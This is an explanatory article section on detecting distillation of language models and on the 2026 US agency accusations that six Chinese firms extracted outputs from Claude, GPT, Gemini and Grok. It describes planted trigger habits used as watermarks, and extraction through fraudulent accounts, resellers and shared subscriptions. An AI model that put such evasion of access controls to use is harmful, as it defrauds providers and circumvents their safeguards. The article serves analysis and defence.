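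Detecting distillation requires a trait that student models pick up and independently trained models lack, such as the planted habit of answering in French when a prompt contains a woman's name. An owner could plant a similarly odd habit in a model and look for it in suspect models, but this is a form of watermarking and has drawbacks. Cao and colleagues cite a method that lowered an ImageNet model's accuracy by 0.5% with just 20 watermarked inputs, and Li and colleagues cite evidence that watermarks may not survive distillation. A suspect model could also have picked up the habit from outputs of the owner's model circulating on the web, even if its developer never queried that model.

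### The 2026 distillation accusations

On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American language models on an industrial scale. In a joint cybersecurity advisory, the agencies say that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They describe how the companies allegedly gained access, including through resellers that hid users' identities and through premium subscriptions shared among developers. They also name particular models, alleging for example that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

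These claims concern access to the American models and the use of their outputs, not how similar the resulting models are. Some of the dates are also puzzling. The agencies list models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until September 2025. DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025, before most of the listed models were available, so those models could only have contributed to later versions.

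The figures published by American companies are also access records. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Lawfare, Google cited an attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba another 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. These came from just over 3,500 accounts, or roughly 43,000 exchanges per account in three months, which suggests automated use.

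Access records can show who queried which model, which a similarity score can't. But heavy use doesn't prove distillation, since the agencies themselves say MiniMax also used Claude Code for its own software development. The records also don't show how much a model gained from the outputs its developer collected. In April, the White House official Michael Kratsios said that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Similar performance is the weakest form of similarity, and independent developers can achieve it too. Measuring how much distillation contributed would require training the same model without the American outputs, and only the accused company has the data and code to do that.

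Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers worldwide use, including American ones. Writing in the state-run *Global Times*, Chen and Li objected that the agencies had provided no evidence. The agencies' allegations were specific, but outsiders can't check a list of models and dates without the underlying records. Anthropic accused Alibaba in June, and the company had not answered the newspaper's request for comment by the time Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*.
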